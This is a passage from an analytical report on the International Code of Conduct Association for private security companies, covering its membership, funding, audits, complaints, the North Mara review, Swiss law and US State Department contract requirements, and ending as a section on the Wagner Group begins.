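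The 2021 amendments wrote a third class, affiliates, into the Code. They have no vote and no deadline.

| Class | Basis for joining | Time limit | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified member | Certificate under a recognized standard, plus any further information the board requires | Renewal every three years | Yes |
| Transitional member | Review of policies and a commitment to seek certification | Two years under the 2017 rules | Yes |
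| Affiliate | Commitment to operate consistently with the Code | None | No |

Companies in all three classes must report to the Association and accept its monitoring. They may not call themselves certified until the Association has certified them, but a client who sees only the Association's name could easily miss the difference. For example, the Association gave NEC Security Services in Uganda a transitional certificate because its policies and procedures had passed an evaluation and it had committed to becoming certified (ICoCA, 2024). The certificate runs for 28 months, so the two-year limit appears to have become more flexible.

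A transitional member that misses its deadline loses its membership but may be able to stay on as an affiliate. The Association's secretariat sees the lower classes as a way to bring companies in and help them improve. It also reports that some affiliates remain affiliates because they cannot obtain the required certification to an international (ISO) management standard, or because their customers do not ask for it. The lower classes make the Association more accessible to small companies in poor countries, but also let some remain uncertified indefinitely.

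### Who pays

Before the Association opened, the steering committee projected a five-year budget in which governments would pay about 48% of the costs, companies 43%, and civil society and other sources 9%. Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia had pledged money. The founders therefore did not expect company dues to cover the whole cost.

Companies paid $1,000 to join, plus a first-year fee that rose with revenue, from $2,500 for companies with up to $3 million to $9,000 for any company with more than $20 million. Some critics thought the fees too low. Buzatu reasonably argues that a mix of funders makes the Association more credible, but several of the governments that fund it also hire the companies it oversees.

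Money still affects what the Association does. ICoCA (2026) recorded in the minutes of its April 2026 board meeting that a review of dues might go to that year's general assembly because of exchange-rate losses between the dollar and the Swiss franc. The secretariat was also seeking sponsors for case studies of good practice, at about £20,000 each. It had made Ukraine a priority for its guidance on hiring veterans, partly because Swiss funding might be available.

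### Membership since 2013

The Association has far fewer companies than the Code had signatories. Some of this loss was healthy, because firms that wanted only a free label had little reason to accept the fees, reports and possible suspension that come with membership. On 30 September 2025 the Association had 172 member and affiliate companies (ICoCA, 2025), along with 60 civil society members and 80 observers, a non-voting category open to clients and other supporters. In the quarter ending that day, it received 22 applications, approved four companies and removed two.

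By April 2026 the number of companies had reached 189, and more than half of the members and affiliates were certified. They worked in 97 countries and 10 maritime areas. The secretariat told the board that tender requirements had caused much of the growth, especially in Iraq and Somalia.

None of these figures gives a share of the industry. That share would be hard to estimate reliably, because the Code's definition of security services ranges from guard dogs to weapons systems, and Saner found little information about companies in developing countries. A count of companies also gives a firm with 50 guards the same weight as one with 50,000.

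Governments have been slower to join. The Association had three government members in 2017 and eight in September 2025: Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay. ICoCA's *Shaping Private Security Governance in the Americas* reports that Belize joined in late 2025 and Panama in early 2026. These additions bring the total to ten, compared with 61 states in the Montreux Document. Only six of the 17 states that drafted that document belong to the Association, and Iraq and Afghanistan are among the eleven that do not. The secretariat told the board that years of trying different approaches to governments had produced limited results.

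Membership is also weak evidence that a government regulates well at home. In an interview with ICoCA (2026) about joining, Belize described its private security industry as "virtually self-regulated".

### Company vetoes and civil society's resources

Three industry directors can block a decision that the other nine support. This matters most in discipline, because the board decides whether a company must correct a breach and whether to begin suspending the company. Industry directors may be judging a competitor or business partner, though the Articles require the board to adopt rules on conflicts of interest.

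The executive director can start a field review unless the board votes against it. That vote must meet the same threshold, so the industry directors cannot stop a review by themselves, although they could block action on its findings.

Buzatu responds to the veto problem by arguing that weighted voting encourages consensus, and the steering committee's experience supports her. But a group can also delay the board's decisions by failing to attend. At the April 2026 meeting, one industry director sent two alternates who did not count towards the quorum, leaving the industry group short of the two directors it needed. The board could discuss its business but not formally adopt resolutions. Nothing in the minutes suggests that the absence was deliberate, and the board planned to confirm its approval of earlier minutes by email.

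Civil society groups have the same formal veto, but using it well requires time to read audits, travel and follow up complaints. Their directors, like the others, are unpaid, and many of the groups have no commercial reason to spend money on the work. Companies and governments are the obvious funders, but the Articles require civil society members to be independent, and substantial funding from either source can count against them.

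The founders had seen what happened in a similar scheme without such a rule, the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights for mining and oil companies. Amnesty International and Oxfam left it after criticism that it had no independent oversight, and consultants to companies then made up most of its civil society group.

The Association has responded to the shortage of resources with a civil society strategy, now about three years old, that covers monitoring, work with companies and advocacy. Three projects support it, one of which includes training in six countries, among them Nigeria, Iraq and Colombia. The secretariat also credits civil society members with helping to bring in Belize and Panama. Project money can pay for training and research, but it does not give these groups a regular income for scrutinizing the companies they share the board with.

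## How the Association checks companies and what it has found

A security company that wants full membership in the Association hires an outside auditor. The Association's secretariat in Geneva reviews the audit and asks further questions about human rights. The secretariat then monitors the company for as long as it is a member and handles complaints about it.

### From application to certificate

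An application starts with background checks, which are probably fairly light. In its 2024–25 annual report, ICoCA (2025) states that joining fees largely cover the cost of processing applications and doing these checks. Joining fees for 2024 totalled about 33,000 Swiss francs.

To become certified, the company also needs a certificate under one of three standards that ICoCA recognizes. PSC.1 and its international counterpart, ISO 18788, cover security operations in general. ISO 28007 is for companies that put armed guards on ships.

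All three are management standards. They describe the policies, records, training and internal checks a company should have, and the auditor looks for evidence that the company has and uses them. For example, a certificate can show that a company has a procedure for investigating shootings, but not that its guards shoot only when the Code allows it. An equivalent certificate for an AI developer would confirm that it had a process for testing its models, but would not require anyone outside the company to test them.

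The auditing firm needs accreditation from a national accreditation service that belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, a worldwide network whose members recognize one another's work. Where a service has no scheme for a particular security standard, the Association can accept a firm with a general accreditation for auditing management systems. If a specific scheme opens later, the firm has one year to qualify under it. The security company chooses and pays the auditor, as companies normally do for ISO certificates.

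None of the standards was written to match the Code exactly, so the board compares each one with the Code before recognizing it. Under the certification procedure (ICoCA, 2020), anything the standard leaves out goes onto a list of extra information about the human rights and humanitarian impact of a company's operations. Every company that relies on that standard must supply this information. Members and observers can comment on the draft list before the board votes on it.

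The secretariat reviews the company's certificate and extra information, then sends the board a summary and a recommendation. In the summary, it must confirm that the auditor is independent of the company and state what proportion of the company's sites the audit covered. If the secretariat is inclined to recommend rejection, it must first try to resolve the problems with the company. The board makes the decision and can also send the company advice that the Association does not publish.

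The Association's certificate lasts three years and applies only to the places and operations that the auditor examined. If a company guards 40 sites and the auditor examined five, the certificate does not cover the other 35. A client hiring the company for one of those 35 sites could easily miss this.

The number of certified companies rose from 58 in October 2023 to 85 two years later. Ten companies renewed their certification in the year to October 2023, and the secretariat reported 17 renewals to the board in April 2026. A director asked how often renewals turned up problems. According to the minutes, published by ICoCA, the secretariat replied that significant issues were rare, because the Association monitors companies continuously and they have already met the requirements once. That may be true, but a superficial renewal process would also find few problems, and the minutes do not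 include the number of refusals, which would help to show which explanation is right.

### Monitoring between audits

Every company, including uncertified affiliates, must complete a self-assessment each year. The secretariat compares the answers with about 550 indicators drawn from the Code, on subjects such as the use of force, child labor, weapons storage and insurance, and sends the company feedback on any gaps, according to the Association's 2022–23 annual report (ICoCA, 2023). After receiving feedback, some companies added missing policies or improved inadequate ones, including those on incident reporting, bribery and sexual exploitation.

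The Association does not treat a gap as evidence that a company has breached the Code, since it expects every company to have something to improve. It reserves the right to verify the answers but has little capacity to do so. Checking 177 companies against 550 indicators requires nearly 100,000 comparisons a year. In 2024 the Association had no more than ten full-time staff, who also ran training courses, recruited members and organized conferences.

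To learn about problems that companies do not report, the secretariat follows news from around the world in several languages and relies on local organizations. ICoCA's *Monitoring* says that more than forty civil society groups act as the Association's "eyes and ears". In Nigeria, for example, the Association trained groups that then monitored private guards in ten states during an election.

Site visits could provide better evidence than any of this. The executive director can begin a field review if available information or a risk assessment points to a need for one, or if a member asks for it. But the guards usually work on a client's property, and the client can refuse to let the Association in. ICoCA's *Procédures relatives aux rapports, au suivi et à l'évaluation de la performance* (2020), the French text of the monitoring procedure, allows the executive director to ask for a meeting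 with a reluctant client to explain the review and offer changes to it. If the client still refuses, the company is not to blame as long as it tried in good faith to get consent. Clients seem increasingly willing to allow visits. The secretariat told the board in April 2026 that invitations had increased notably, and that one from TotalEnergies in Uganda would have been unthinkable several years earlier.

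Many of the Association's trips are for meetings and recruitment rather than inspection. Its staff visited nine countries in the year to October 2023, and the annual report lists the aims as meeting existing members, recruiting new ones, and talking to clients, civil society groups and regulators. Companies often asked the visiting staff for more visits, and even for regular compliance checks and audits, because they thought these would make membership more valuable. The Association's travel spending fell from 134,000 francs in 2023 to about 77,000 in 2024, which was under 4% of its total spending that year.

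If the secretariat finds an apparent breach, it first asks the company for an explanation. Many cases end in a confidential discussion about how to improve. The executive director can refer a more serious or persistent case to the board, which may require corrective action by an agreed date and closer reporting in the meantime. If the company misses the date without taking reasonable action, the board must start suspension proceedings. The board can also issue a public statement about a company after consulting those involved and weighing the effects on the company, the industry and the Association.

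The checks on governments have weakened. A 2023 amendment to the Articles removed member governments' duty to report on their own implementation of the Montreux Document and the Code, and opened membership to governments that had not joined Montreux. ICoCA said the change reflected the diversity of its other members and its geographical reach. The change may help with recruitment, but companies are now the only members with a general duty to report on themselves.

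### How a complaint proceeds

The Association's published complaint figures don't include details of individual cases, so this example of how the procedure works is hypothetical. Suppose guards from a certified company beat a man outside a warehouse, and the company ignores his letters.

ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* invites complaints from anyone who has suffered harm or has reason to believe that a breach of the Code has occurred or is about to occur. The Articles are narrower, requiring both a specific allegation that would amount to a breach if true and harm to the complainant or someone the complainant represents. A campaign group that had heard about the beating could report it to the secretariat for use in the secretariat's monitoring, but it would need to represent the man to make a formal complaint.

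A complainant, or someone acting for them, names the company, describes what happened, where and when, and declares that the account is true. Complainants who fear reprisals can withhold their names, as long as the secretariat can reach a representative. If something is missing, the secretariat returns the complaint with an explanation, and the complainant can correct and resubmit it.

The secretariat then decides whether the complaint is admissible. It rejects frivolous complaints and purely contractual or personnel disputes. Excluding these disputes matters for guards, because the Association lists unpaid salaries and breaches of employment contracts among the issues that complainants raise.

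A beating may also be a crime, so the secretariat finds out which police force or prosecutor is responsible and tells the man. The Association may report the allegation to the authorities itself, after consulting him and the board's leadership. It stops work on the complaint until the board decides whether to refer the case and whether to continue with any part of it.

If the Association continues, ICoCA's *Procédures relatives a la reception et au tratement des plaintes* (2020) directs the secretariat to start by examining the grievance procedure that the Code requires the company to have, rather than whether the guards beat the man. If the procedure looks adequate, the secretariat has 30 days to tell the man how he can pursue his claim through the company, its client, an arbitrator or a court.

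If the procedure looks inadequate, as it might here because the company ignored his letters, the board can recommend that the company fix it. Within 60 days of receiving the complaint, the Association offers the man three options: he can have the secretariat help the two sides reach a settlement (a service known as good offices), ask for an independent mediator acceptable to everyone, or take his claim to another body. The secretariat may explain how these options work, but it must stay neutral, so it can't represent him or advise him on his case.

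Mediation could lead to compensation only if the company agreed to pay, because the Association cannot order it to. The board may also consider the complaint dealt with once the man has chosen one of the suggested procedures, even if it has not yet produced a result. The secretariat then closes the file, as it does if he rejects every option. The company must still fix its grievance procedure, and the board can suspend or expel it if it fails to do so or does not cooperate in good faith.

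The man could therefore complete the entire procedure without the Association deciding whether the guards attacked him. The secretariat can send the matter to the monitoring side, where the board may require the company to correct the breach itself. Even then, the remedy would be a change in the company's conduct, not money for the victim.

Everyone involved in a complaint must agree in writing to keep the details confidential. Unless the board decides otherwise, the procedure provides for a public register with the date of each complaint, the company's name, the type of breach alleged and the outcome. But the complaints page gives only totals.

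### Complaints and terminations by year

ICoCA's *Member Monitoring 2021 Summary* (2022), its *Member Monitoring 2022 Summary* (2023) and its summary page for 2025 use the same format, counting complaints, open "compliance concerns" (possible breaches that the secretariat is looking into) and terminations of membership or affiliate status.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 7 | 5 | 14 |
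| Complaints alleging a breach of the Code | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Open compliance concerns | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Of which, misconduct by personnel | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Terminations | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Of which, missing self-assessment | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Of which, lack of good-faith cooperation | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The Association also received five complaints in 2024, and companies reported only five incidents to it, two of which involved the use of force. That is a very low number for companies working in about a hundred countries, some of them with armed guards. Companies do not have to send the Association their incident reports, so it probably hears about only some incidents.

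The rise in open misconduct concerns from one in 2022 to ten in 2025 is the largest change in the table. Membership also grew over those years, but not nearly tenfold. Guards may have behaved worse, or the Association and its local partners may have become better at noticing misconduct. The summaries don't contain enough information to tell which.

The Association's complaint figures are not entirely reliable. The 2021 summary counts two complaints alleging a breach that year, but gives the total since the Association began operating as zero. The complaints page counts 48 complaints from 2015 to 2024, so the 14 from 2025 should bring the total to 62, but the 2025 page gives 57. The Association may have reclassified some complaints, but it does not explain the difference.

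Three of the 18 terminations in these three years followed a missing self-assessment, and three followed a lack of good-faith cooperation. The other 12 have no published reason. Some of these companies may have stopped paying dues, gone out of business or missed the deadline for certification. None of the published reasons is abuse by guards, although a company accused of abuse could be among those that failed to cooperate. The summaries contain no figures on how often the board has used the milder measures of suspension and corrective action plans.

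In its membership update for July to September 2025, ICoCA (2025) reported that "2 companies were terminated", without naming them or giving a reason. The annual report covers the twelve months to the end of October 2025, which include that quarter, but lists no terminations. The monitoring page for 2025 lists one, and gives neither a missing self-assessment nor a lack of cooperation as the reason. The quarterly update may use a broader definition that includes companies leaving voluntarily. A client could not tell from these documents whether either company had lost its membership for misconduct.

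### The review at North Mara

The North Mara gold mine in northern Tanzania, owned by the Canadian company Barrick, has a long history of violence between security forces and local people, many of them Indigenous Kuria. Twenty-one Tanzanians sued Barrick in Canada in November 2022 over alleged shootings, torture, rape and killings by police at the mine, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *21 Indigenous Kurya community members file lawsuit in Canada against Barrick Gold*. Human Rights Watch's *Tanzania* (2024) linked police guarding the mine to at least six killings between February and June 2024. The police said those killed and injured had invaded the mine to dig for gold. *Reported Violence against Indigenous Kuria by Mine Police* (Coumans, 2024) presents accounts collected from alleged victims during fieldwork for the campaign group MiningWatch Canada.

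The private guards at the mine worked for SGA Tanzania, part of a group that the Association had certified. In April 2024, six United Nations working groups and special rapporteurs wrote a joint letter alleging human rights violations at the mine, including by SGA Tanzania. The Association found the specific allegations against the company unclear, but decided to carry out a field review.

Staff interviewed civil society groups that knew the area before visiting the mine from 11 to 13 December 2024. During the visit, they met guards, mine managers, community representatives and police, including the regional commander. They also attended a community meeting and saw a little of the nearby villages as they drove through. They wanted to know whether the guards and managers followed the Code, and whether the contract was compatible with the Code and human rights law.

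In its public summary, ICoCA (2024) reports that it found no evidence that SGA was breaching the Code and no credible evidence implicating the company in abuses. The guards carried no weapons, not even batons. They had instructions to withdraw from confrontations and, if intruders ignored them or threatened violence, to call the police, who then took over. ICoCA attributes the absence of injuries among private guards in 2024 to this policy. It also reports that relations with the community seemed to be improving, since mine staff could move freely in the town, which had been impossible a few years earlier.

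These findings are plausible, but most of the serious allegations were about the police, whom the review did not cover. RAID, a British group that investigates corporate abuses, says that the mine pays, equips, feeds and houses about 150 police officers under a signed agreement. It also says that Barrick had disarmed a previous private security team. Former security staff told RAID that this would give the police a larger role and lead to more violence. Local leaders thought that Barrick relied on the police to limit its legal liability.

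If RAID is right, a site with unarmed guards may still be unsafe for local people, because the guards avoid violence partly by handing confrontations over to armed police. The Association's conclusion that the contract was compatible with human rights law depends on what happens next, which it did not investigate. A non-profit association with about ten staff could hardly investigate a foreign police force on its own authority, but it could have limited its conclusion to what the guards did.

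The summary treats SGA Tanzania as certified because its parent group is. But the Association's certificates cover only the operations the auditor examined, and the summary does not mention whether any auditor had visited North Mara.

The Association was also on friendly terms with both companies. ICoCA's *Due Diligence for Responsible Security in Tanzania* (2025) thanks Barrick, one of the Association's observers, for hosting the visit. SGA pays dues to the Association and invited its staff to a 40th anniversary celebration during the same trip. In 2023 the Association had spent three days at another Tanzanian gold mine documenting SGA's work there as an example of good practice, and in March 2026 it held an award ceremony with SGA in Kenya. These ties don't show that the review was wrong, but an inspector that also promotes the companies it inspects will find it harder to convince people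 who already distrust those companies.

It is difficult to say what the review changed. The Association gave SGA and Barrick a detailed report and recommendations but published neither. In a two-page summary published in September 2025, nine months after the visit, the Association said it was confident that incidents would keep falling if the companies gave the recommendations due consideration. It also said it had agreed to return and document the steps they were taking. Its annual report two months later still described the return visit as something it had agreed to do.

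### Criticisms and the Association's answers

The Association keeps almost everything it learns about a company private, including the company's self-assessments, discussions about its failings and the details of complaints. A 2019 agreement with Switzerland also protects the confidentiality of the Association's documents. The Association argues that companies will be more honest about their problems if competitors and clients can't read about them, and that the agreement strengthens its independence. Complainants may also need secrecy, because some risk retaliation.

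This is a good reason to protect witnesses and to keep a company's early admissions private. It doesn't explain why the complaints page omits names and outcomes that the Association's procedure allows it to publish. The Association seems to accept part of the criticism, since its 2024–25 annual report lists more public reporting on monitoring and complaints among its priorities for the following year.

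**Few sanctions.** Eighteen terminations in three years are weak evidence of active enforcement, because most have no published explanation and only one came in 2025. The Association's approach is to help companies improve, and an expelled company no longer has to answer its questions. This approach makes more sense for a small firm with a weak bribery policy than for a company whose guards have killed someone. The Association has published no sanction for a killing by guards, so other companies have little reason to expect one.

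Security companies pay their own auditors, so an auditor that fails a client may lose the next contract, and a company can look for a more lenient firm. The accreditation rules limit this to some extent, because an auditor that issues careless certificates risks losing its accreditation. The secretariat also checks the auditor's independence and asks its own questions, but it works mostly from documents that the company supplies and has few staff to visit sites. Subcontractors are a particular weakness, because a certified company can pass work to a smaller firm that no auditor has seen. In April 2026, the secretariat named closer oversight of subcontracting relationships as a priority.

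**The complaints procedure gives victims little remedy.** It refers them elsewhere, which falls short of what civil society groups asked for in 2013. One argument for referring them is that courts and mediators are better placed to judge evidence and award damages. But in many countries where the Association's members work, the courts are slow, expensive or unwilling to hear such cases. The Association acknowledges that prosecutors have rarely succeeded in cases of corporate complicity in abuses by private security providers, and that most victims have received neither justice nor an appropriate remedy.

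The Association's main response is the Corporate Accountability Initiative, which it launched in August 2025 with seven civil society organizations and funding from the European Union. Over three years, the project will help local groups in six countries, including Iraq, Nigeria and Colombia, document abuses linked to companies' use of private security and take cases to court. Twenty people from ten organizations attended the first regional training, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The project could give some victims a better chance of compensation than the complaints procedure does, but a court would make any award, and the Association would gain no new powers.

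### Whether members behave better than other companies

No published study appears to show that members of the Association behave better than similar companies outside it. Penel and Petersohn's data on violence against civilians end in 2011, two years before the Association opened. The data also concern governments that hired companies, rather than whether companies followed the Code.

The Association's own evidence is about policies and training. Its 2022 self-assessments showed that companies as a group had better human rights policies and procedures than in 2021, especially for assessing risks before starting work. By late 2023, about 500 security personnel had completed its online course on the use of force, and more than 2,000 had taken the one on preventing sexual exploitation. These are real changes, and companies made some of them because the secretariat had pointed out gaps. But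 the companies described their own policies, the group of companies changed from year to year, and the self-assessments didn't compare members with non-members. Guards who complete a course may also still use excessive force.

It would be hard to compare members fairly with other companies. Companies that already behave well may find it easier to join, which would make membership look more effective than it is. Members may also record and report more incidents than other companies, which would make them look worse. Researchers could partly avoid the first problem by studying companies that joined only because a client began to require it, and comparing their conduct before and after joining. Iraq and Somalia would be good places to start, because many companies there joined for this reason.

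In March 2023 the Association surveyed about 1,000 guards in each of Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda about their working conditions. A similar survey that recorded each guard's employer could compare pay, hours and training at member and non-member companies. The most useful records on the use of force are the incident reports that the Code already requires members to write, but most of these remain in the companies' own files.

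## Swiss law and government contracts as sources of binding force

The Association can expel a company but can't stop it from operating. Switzerland made expulsion more damaging by writing the Code into a statute, and several public buyers did so by making membership a condition of their security contracts.

### Whom the Swiss act covers

In 2010 the British security company Aegis moved its registered seat to Switzerland, which had no law on private security services provided abroad. A parliamentary committee wanted to license these companies and inspect them regularly. The government rejected the proposal in May 2011 because it thought licensing would be expensive and require disproportionate checks in war zones, according to EFK's *Prüfung der Umsetzung des Bundesgesetzes über die im Ausland erbrachten privaten Sicherheitsdienstleistungen* (2022), a report by the Swiss federal audit office.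 Parliament chose a lighter system, in which companies declare their planned activities in advance.

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2013) took effect in September 2015. It applies to anyone who sells security services abroad from Switzerland, recruits or trains people in Switzerland for such work, or runs or controls a security company from there. A Swiss holding company must therefore comply even if all its guards are in Iraq. The act also covers prison work, weapons maintenance, training foreign forces and gathering intelligence. It covers bodyguard work and guarding property only in complex environments.

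Every company covered by the act must sign the Code. Under the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA)'s *Guidelines to the Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad (PSSA)*, membership in the Association counts as signing. If a company can't join through no fault of its own, it may submit a letter from the Association confirming this. The act refers to the 2010 version of the Code, and the ministry decides whether later amendments apply. The Association's members, most of them foreign, therefore can't change Swiss law by voting to amend the Code.

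Filing a declaration is free. The declaration describes the work, the client, the staff and their training. The company must then wait up to 14 days while officials decide whether to open a review. A review, which involves the defense ministry and the economic affairs secretariat, should take another 30 days but can last longer. If they and the FDFA disagree, the cabinet decides.

A company must also tell the FDFA if it leaves the Association or is expelled. Officials must ban an activity by any company that does not comply with the Code, so expulsion could end a company's foreign work from Switzerland. Anyone who defies a ban or fails to declare an activity risks up to a year in prison. The maximum is three years for taking a direct part in hostilities, or for providing services that the recipient is likely to use for serious human rights violations. The authority can also liquidate a company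 that ignores a ban.

### What officials have done with it

| Year | Bans | Reviews opened | Declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 1 | 6 | 306 |
| 2017 | 2 | 18 | 457 |
| 2018 | 7 | 16 | 479 |
| 2019 | 2 | 26 | 478 |
| 2020 | 3 | 3 | 495 |
| 2021 (draft figures) | 0 | 3 | 157 |
| 2022 | 0 | 2 | 95 |
| 2023 | 0 | 1 | 95 |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 | 111 |
| 2025 | 0 | 1 | 82 |

The figures show 15 bans against 2,755 declarations, with no bans after 2020. They do not show whether any ban was for a breach of the Code. The figures up to 2021 come from EFK, and the later ones from the FDFA's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of the Federal Act* (2026), its *Private security services provided abroad in 2024* (2025), and two save.ch news items, *Private security services abroad* and *Private security services provided abroad*.

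Having few bans does not prove that the act is weak. EFK points out that companies know the rules and usually propose only work that officials will accept. Companies can also withdraw a declaration before a ban, so the table omits projects that they gave up.

Officials would also struggle to find violations. They have no power to inspect a company outside the declaration and review process, and no mandate to check whether its work abroad matches what it declared. Even during a review, they can search its premises only if the company refuses to cooperate or tries to influence the officials, and by 2022 they had never done so. They depend on tips from embassies and the intelligence service.

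Prosecutions have been rare too. By 2022 the FDFA had filed one criminal complaint, which prosecutors dropped. A second, from 2023, led to a sanction against one person for failing to declare an activity. The FDFA's report on 2025 lists two more complaints that year, one of them partly about possible direct participation in hostilities. Oddly, *Private security services provided abroad in 2025* (2026), the FDFA's press release for that report, says that officials found no evidence of services potentially involving such participation.

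In the best-known ban, in June 2019, the FDFA barred the aircraft maker Pilatus from supporting 55 military training aircraft in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which were fighting in Yemen. A federal court annulled the ban, according to Swissinfo's *Pilatus can continue to work in Saudi Arabia and the UAE*. The judges said that the ministry should have considered the company's importance to Switzerland's economy and security, and that it had made a political judgment that belonged to the cabinet.

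The case helped prompt a review of the rules. From 2021 the government exempted services closely tied to arms exports it had already approved, and declarations fell by about two-thirds.

The act now affects very few guards. It makes the Code compulsory mostly for companies outside the business that the Code was written to regulate. Only 21 companies filed declarations in 2025. Eight of the 82 declared activities involved protecting people, and none involved guarding property. The others included technical support for foreign armed forces and work by investigation agencies, for which the Code's rules on guards and firearms matter much less. Swiss companies also have a negligible share of the world market, which EFK valued at about 120 billion francs in 2020.

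### The State Department's membership clause

Government buyers can impose requirements on any company that wants their contracts, wherever it is based. The US State Department hires armed guards and bodyguards for its diplomats through its Worldwide Protective Services (WPS) program. Shortly before the Association's launch in September 2013, the department announced that it "anticipates incorporating membership" as a requirement for bidders on the next WPS contract. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *State Department to Incorporate International Code of Conduct into Worldwide Protective Services* reproduces the announcement, which made the plan conditional on the Code process advancing as expected and the Association attracting significant industry participation.

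These conditions created a circular problem, since companies had more reason to join if they expected the department to require membership. The announcement probably helped by making such a requirement seem likely.

The next contract, WPS II, went to seven companies in February 2016, according to the State Department's inspector general. A graduate student's case study, published by ICoCA, says that WPS contractors have had to prove membership since 2013, but the terms it describes come from a 2020 tender for the third contract, WPS III.

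Under those terms, a bidder needed a letter from the Association confirming its good standing as a member or transitional member. If several companies bid as a team, the letter had to show that each was an active member and complied with PSC.1, the American audit standard. Subcontractors that provided security services also had to be members, so a bidder could not avoid the requirement by subcontracting that work. The contract, the US State Department's *Worldwide Protective Services III*, was large enough to get companies' attention, with an expected ceiling of $15 billion over as many as ten years.

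It is less clear how strictly the department applied the clause. The case study says that two contractors, Sallyport and Acuity, were not members when they won work under WPS II or at the start of WPS III, and have been certified only since 2022. It infers that they joined to meet their contractual obligations. It also says that four earlier contractors lost their places because they were not certified members or affiliates. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if non-members could win, non-membership alone can't explain why the four lost. The department may have let some winners join after the award.

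The clause probably still applies in 2026, because WPS III can run until 2031 and there is no public sign that the department has dropped the requirement. However, the department has shortened at least one contract. The period for placing orders with the contractor SOC now ends in February 2026 instead of February 2031, according to HigherGov, a website that compiles US contract data.

### Other buyers

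The US Defense Department has relied mainly on the audit standard it commissioned. Its contract rules have required companies that guard people or property abroad to comply with PSC.1 or the international equivalent, but not to join the Association. According to the Association, the department told its general assembly in 2014 that it would treat membership as an indicator of compliance with the Code when choosing contractors.

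A Defense Department contractor can therefore meet the standard without paying the Association's dues or accepting its monitoring. People harmed by the contractor's guards can complain to the contractor or the department, but they can't use the Association's complaints procedure unless the contractor is a member.

Britain and the United Nations take an approach closer to the State Department's, since both require membership in good standing for particular contracts. Britain also helps fund the Association, which gives it another reason to want the scheme to work.

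Private clients vary more. The Association had 82 observers in October 2025, including a growing group of multinational companies that hire many guards, according to ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025). One of them, the oil and gas company OMV, joined that year. A client working group meets every three months to advise the Association. But observers only have to demonstrate support for the principles of the Code and the Association, so an oil company can be an observer and still hire guards from non-members. Of the 177 security companies in the Association at that time, 70 were affiliates without certification, some because their customers had not asked for it.

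### From the Code to a guard contract

The Code, for example, requires companies to train their guards. Swiss law gives this promise consequences by requiring a federal office that hires guards abroad to make sure they have had adequate training, including in self-defense, first aid and dealing with violent people.

The FDFA gives embassies model contracts and job specifications to use when hiring guards. Its security staff visit embassies regularly and, according to the FDFA, check whether the guard companies are meeting their contractual obligations, particularly on training and equipment. A company that promised trained guards and sent untrained ones has broken its contract, regardless of the Association's view.

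The law also lets an embassy hire a company without proper training for up to six months if no properly trained company exists in the area. The contract must set out how the company will improve. If the company is subject to the Swiss act, officials must also ban any activity for which it uses staff without the required training.

State Department guards must complete 164 hours of approved instruction before deployment. Those who do not complete it cannot deploy, which is a quicker and more certain consequence than any in the Association's procedures.

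### Whether buyers enforce the Code better than the Association

ICoCA argues that pressure from clients makes responsible practices "mandatory, not optional". Buyers have helped the Association recruit members. The FDFA says several companies joined after Swiss embassies told them only members could get contracts in complex environments. Tenders have had a similar effect in Iraq, where most of the larger private security companies are now members.

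Buyers can also see things that the Association can't, because they control the site, know the guards and can demand records at any time. The Association needs the client's permission to visit. Under WPS II, for instance, companies had to train their own staff, and the State Department found problems with the quality, oversight and cost of that training, according to the State Department OIG's *Audit of Worldwide Protective Services III Initial Training Consolidation Initiative* (2024). Four of the seven WPS II contractors were long-standing members of the Association, but the department sensibly did not treat membership as a substitute for its own checks.

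However, buyers mostly check what matters to them. A diplomat's life may depend on whether a bodyguard can shoot and give first aid, so the State Department has good reason to supervise training. It has less reason to find out whether guards treated a passing driver fairly, even though the Code exists largely to protect people like that driver, who have no contract to enforce.

The membership clause does little to fill this gap. The Association's letter confirms only that the company is a member in good standing. Because the Association rarely expels anyone, a procurement officer can read the letter without learning anything about the company's conduct. The government and the Association can each end up relying on the other to have checked it.

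Buyers may also overlook a poor record when they have few alternatives. In 2010, three years after the Nisour Square killings, the State Department gave a place on the first WPS contract to International Development Solutions, a joint venture that included an affiliate of the former Blackwater. The Association did not yet exist, but later awards to non-members suggest that the department remained flexible about whom it hired. A government that depended on two or three AI developers would also be tempted to overlook their records.

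On balance, buyers are better than the Association at enforcing the parts of the Code that they have written into their contracts and that benefit them. Neither has a strong record of addressing harm to outsiders.

### If the main buyer loses interest

The United States still requires membership in the Association, so the effect of dropping that requirement is unknown. In November 2025 the US still had a seat on the board. But in its annual report, the Association thanked only Switzerland and Britain for financial contributions that year, although the US had been among the first governments to pledge money.

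The damage would probably be limited, because the Association no longer depends on American contractors for growth. The number of member and affiliate companies has risen by nearly 18% a year since 2022, and the 34 that joined in the year to October 2025 came from 20 countries, including Somalia, Colombia and Ukraine. Many have customers other than the State Department. But a company that joined only to win WPS work would have little reason to keep paying dues, and could leave without breaking any law unless the Swiss act covered it.

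## Companies the Code did not reach

Clients and Swiss law can pressure a company to follow the Code, but only if its client or home government wants it to comply. Russia's Wagner Group and the American guards at Gaza's aid sites worked in wars where nobody with power over them seems to have insisted that they comply.

### The Wagner Group

Wagner was a Russian mercenary force that emerged in 2014 during the fighting in eastern Ukraine. It later fought in Syria and Libya and sold its services to African governments, including those of Mali and the Central African Republic. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with large state catering contracts, denied any link to it until September 2022, when he admitted founding it. By then he was recruiting convicts inside Russian prisons for the war in Ukraine, which he could not have done without the state's permission.

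In June 2023 Prigozhin led a brief mutiny against Russia's military leadership. Days later, President Vladimir Putin said the state had fully financed Wagner, at a cost of about 86 billion rubles (roughly $1 billion) over the previous year. In July he told the newspaper *Kommersant* that Wagner did not exist, because Russia had no law on private military organizations. A home state that followed the Montreux Document would vet and license such a company and punish misconduct, but Russia paid for Wagner without ever giving it a legal status that a regulator could revoke.

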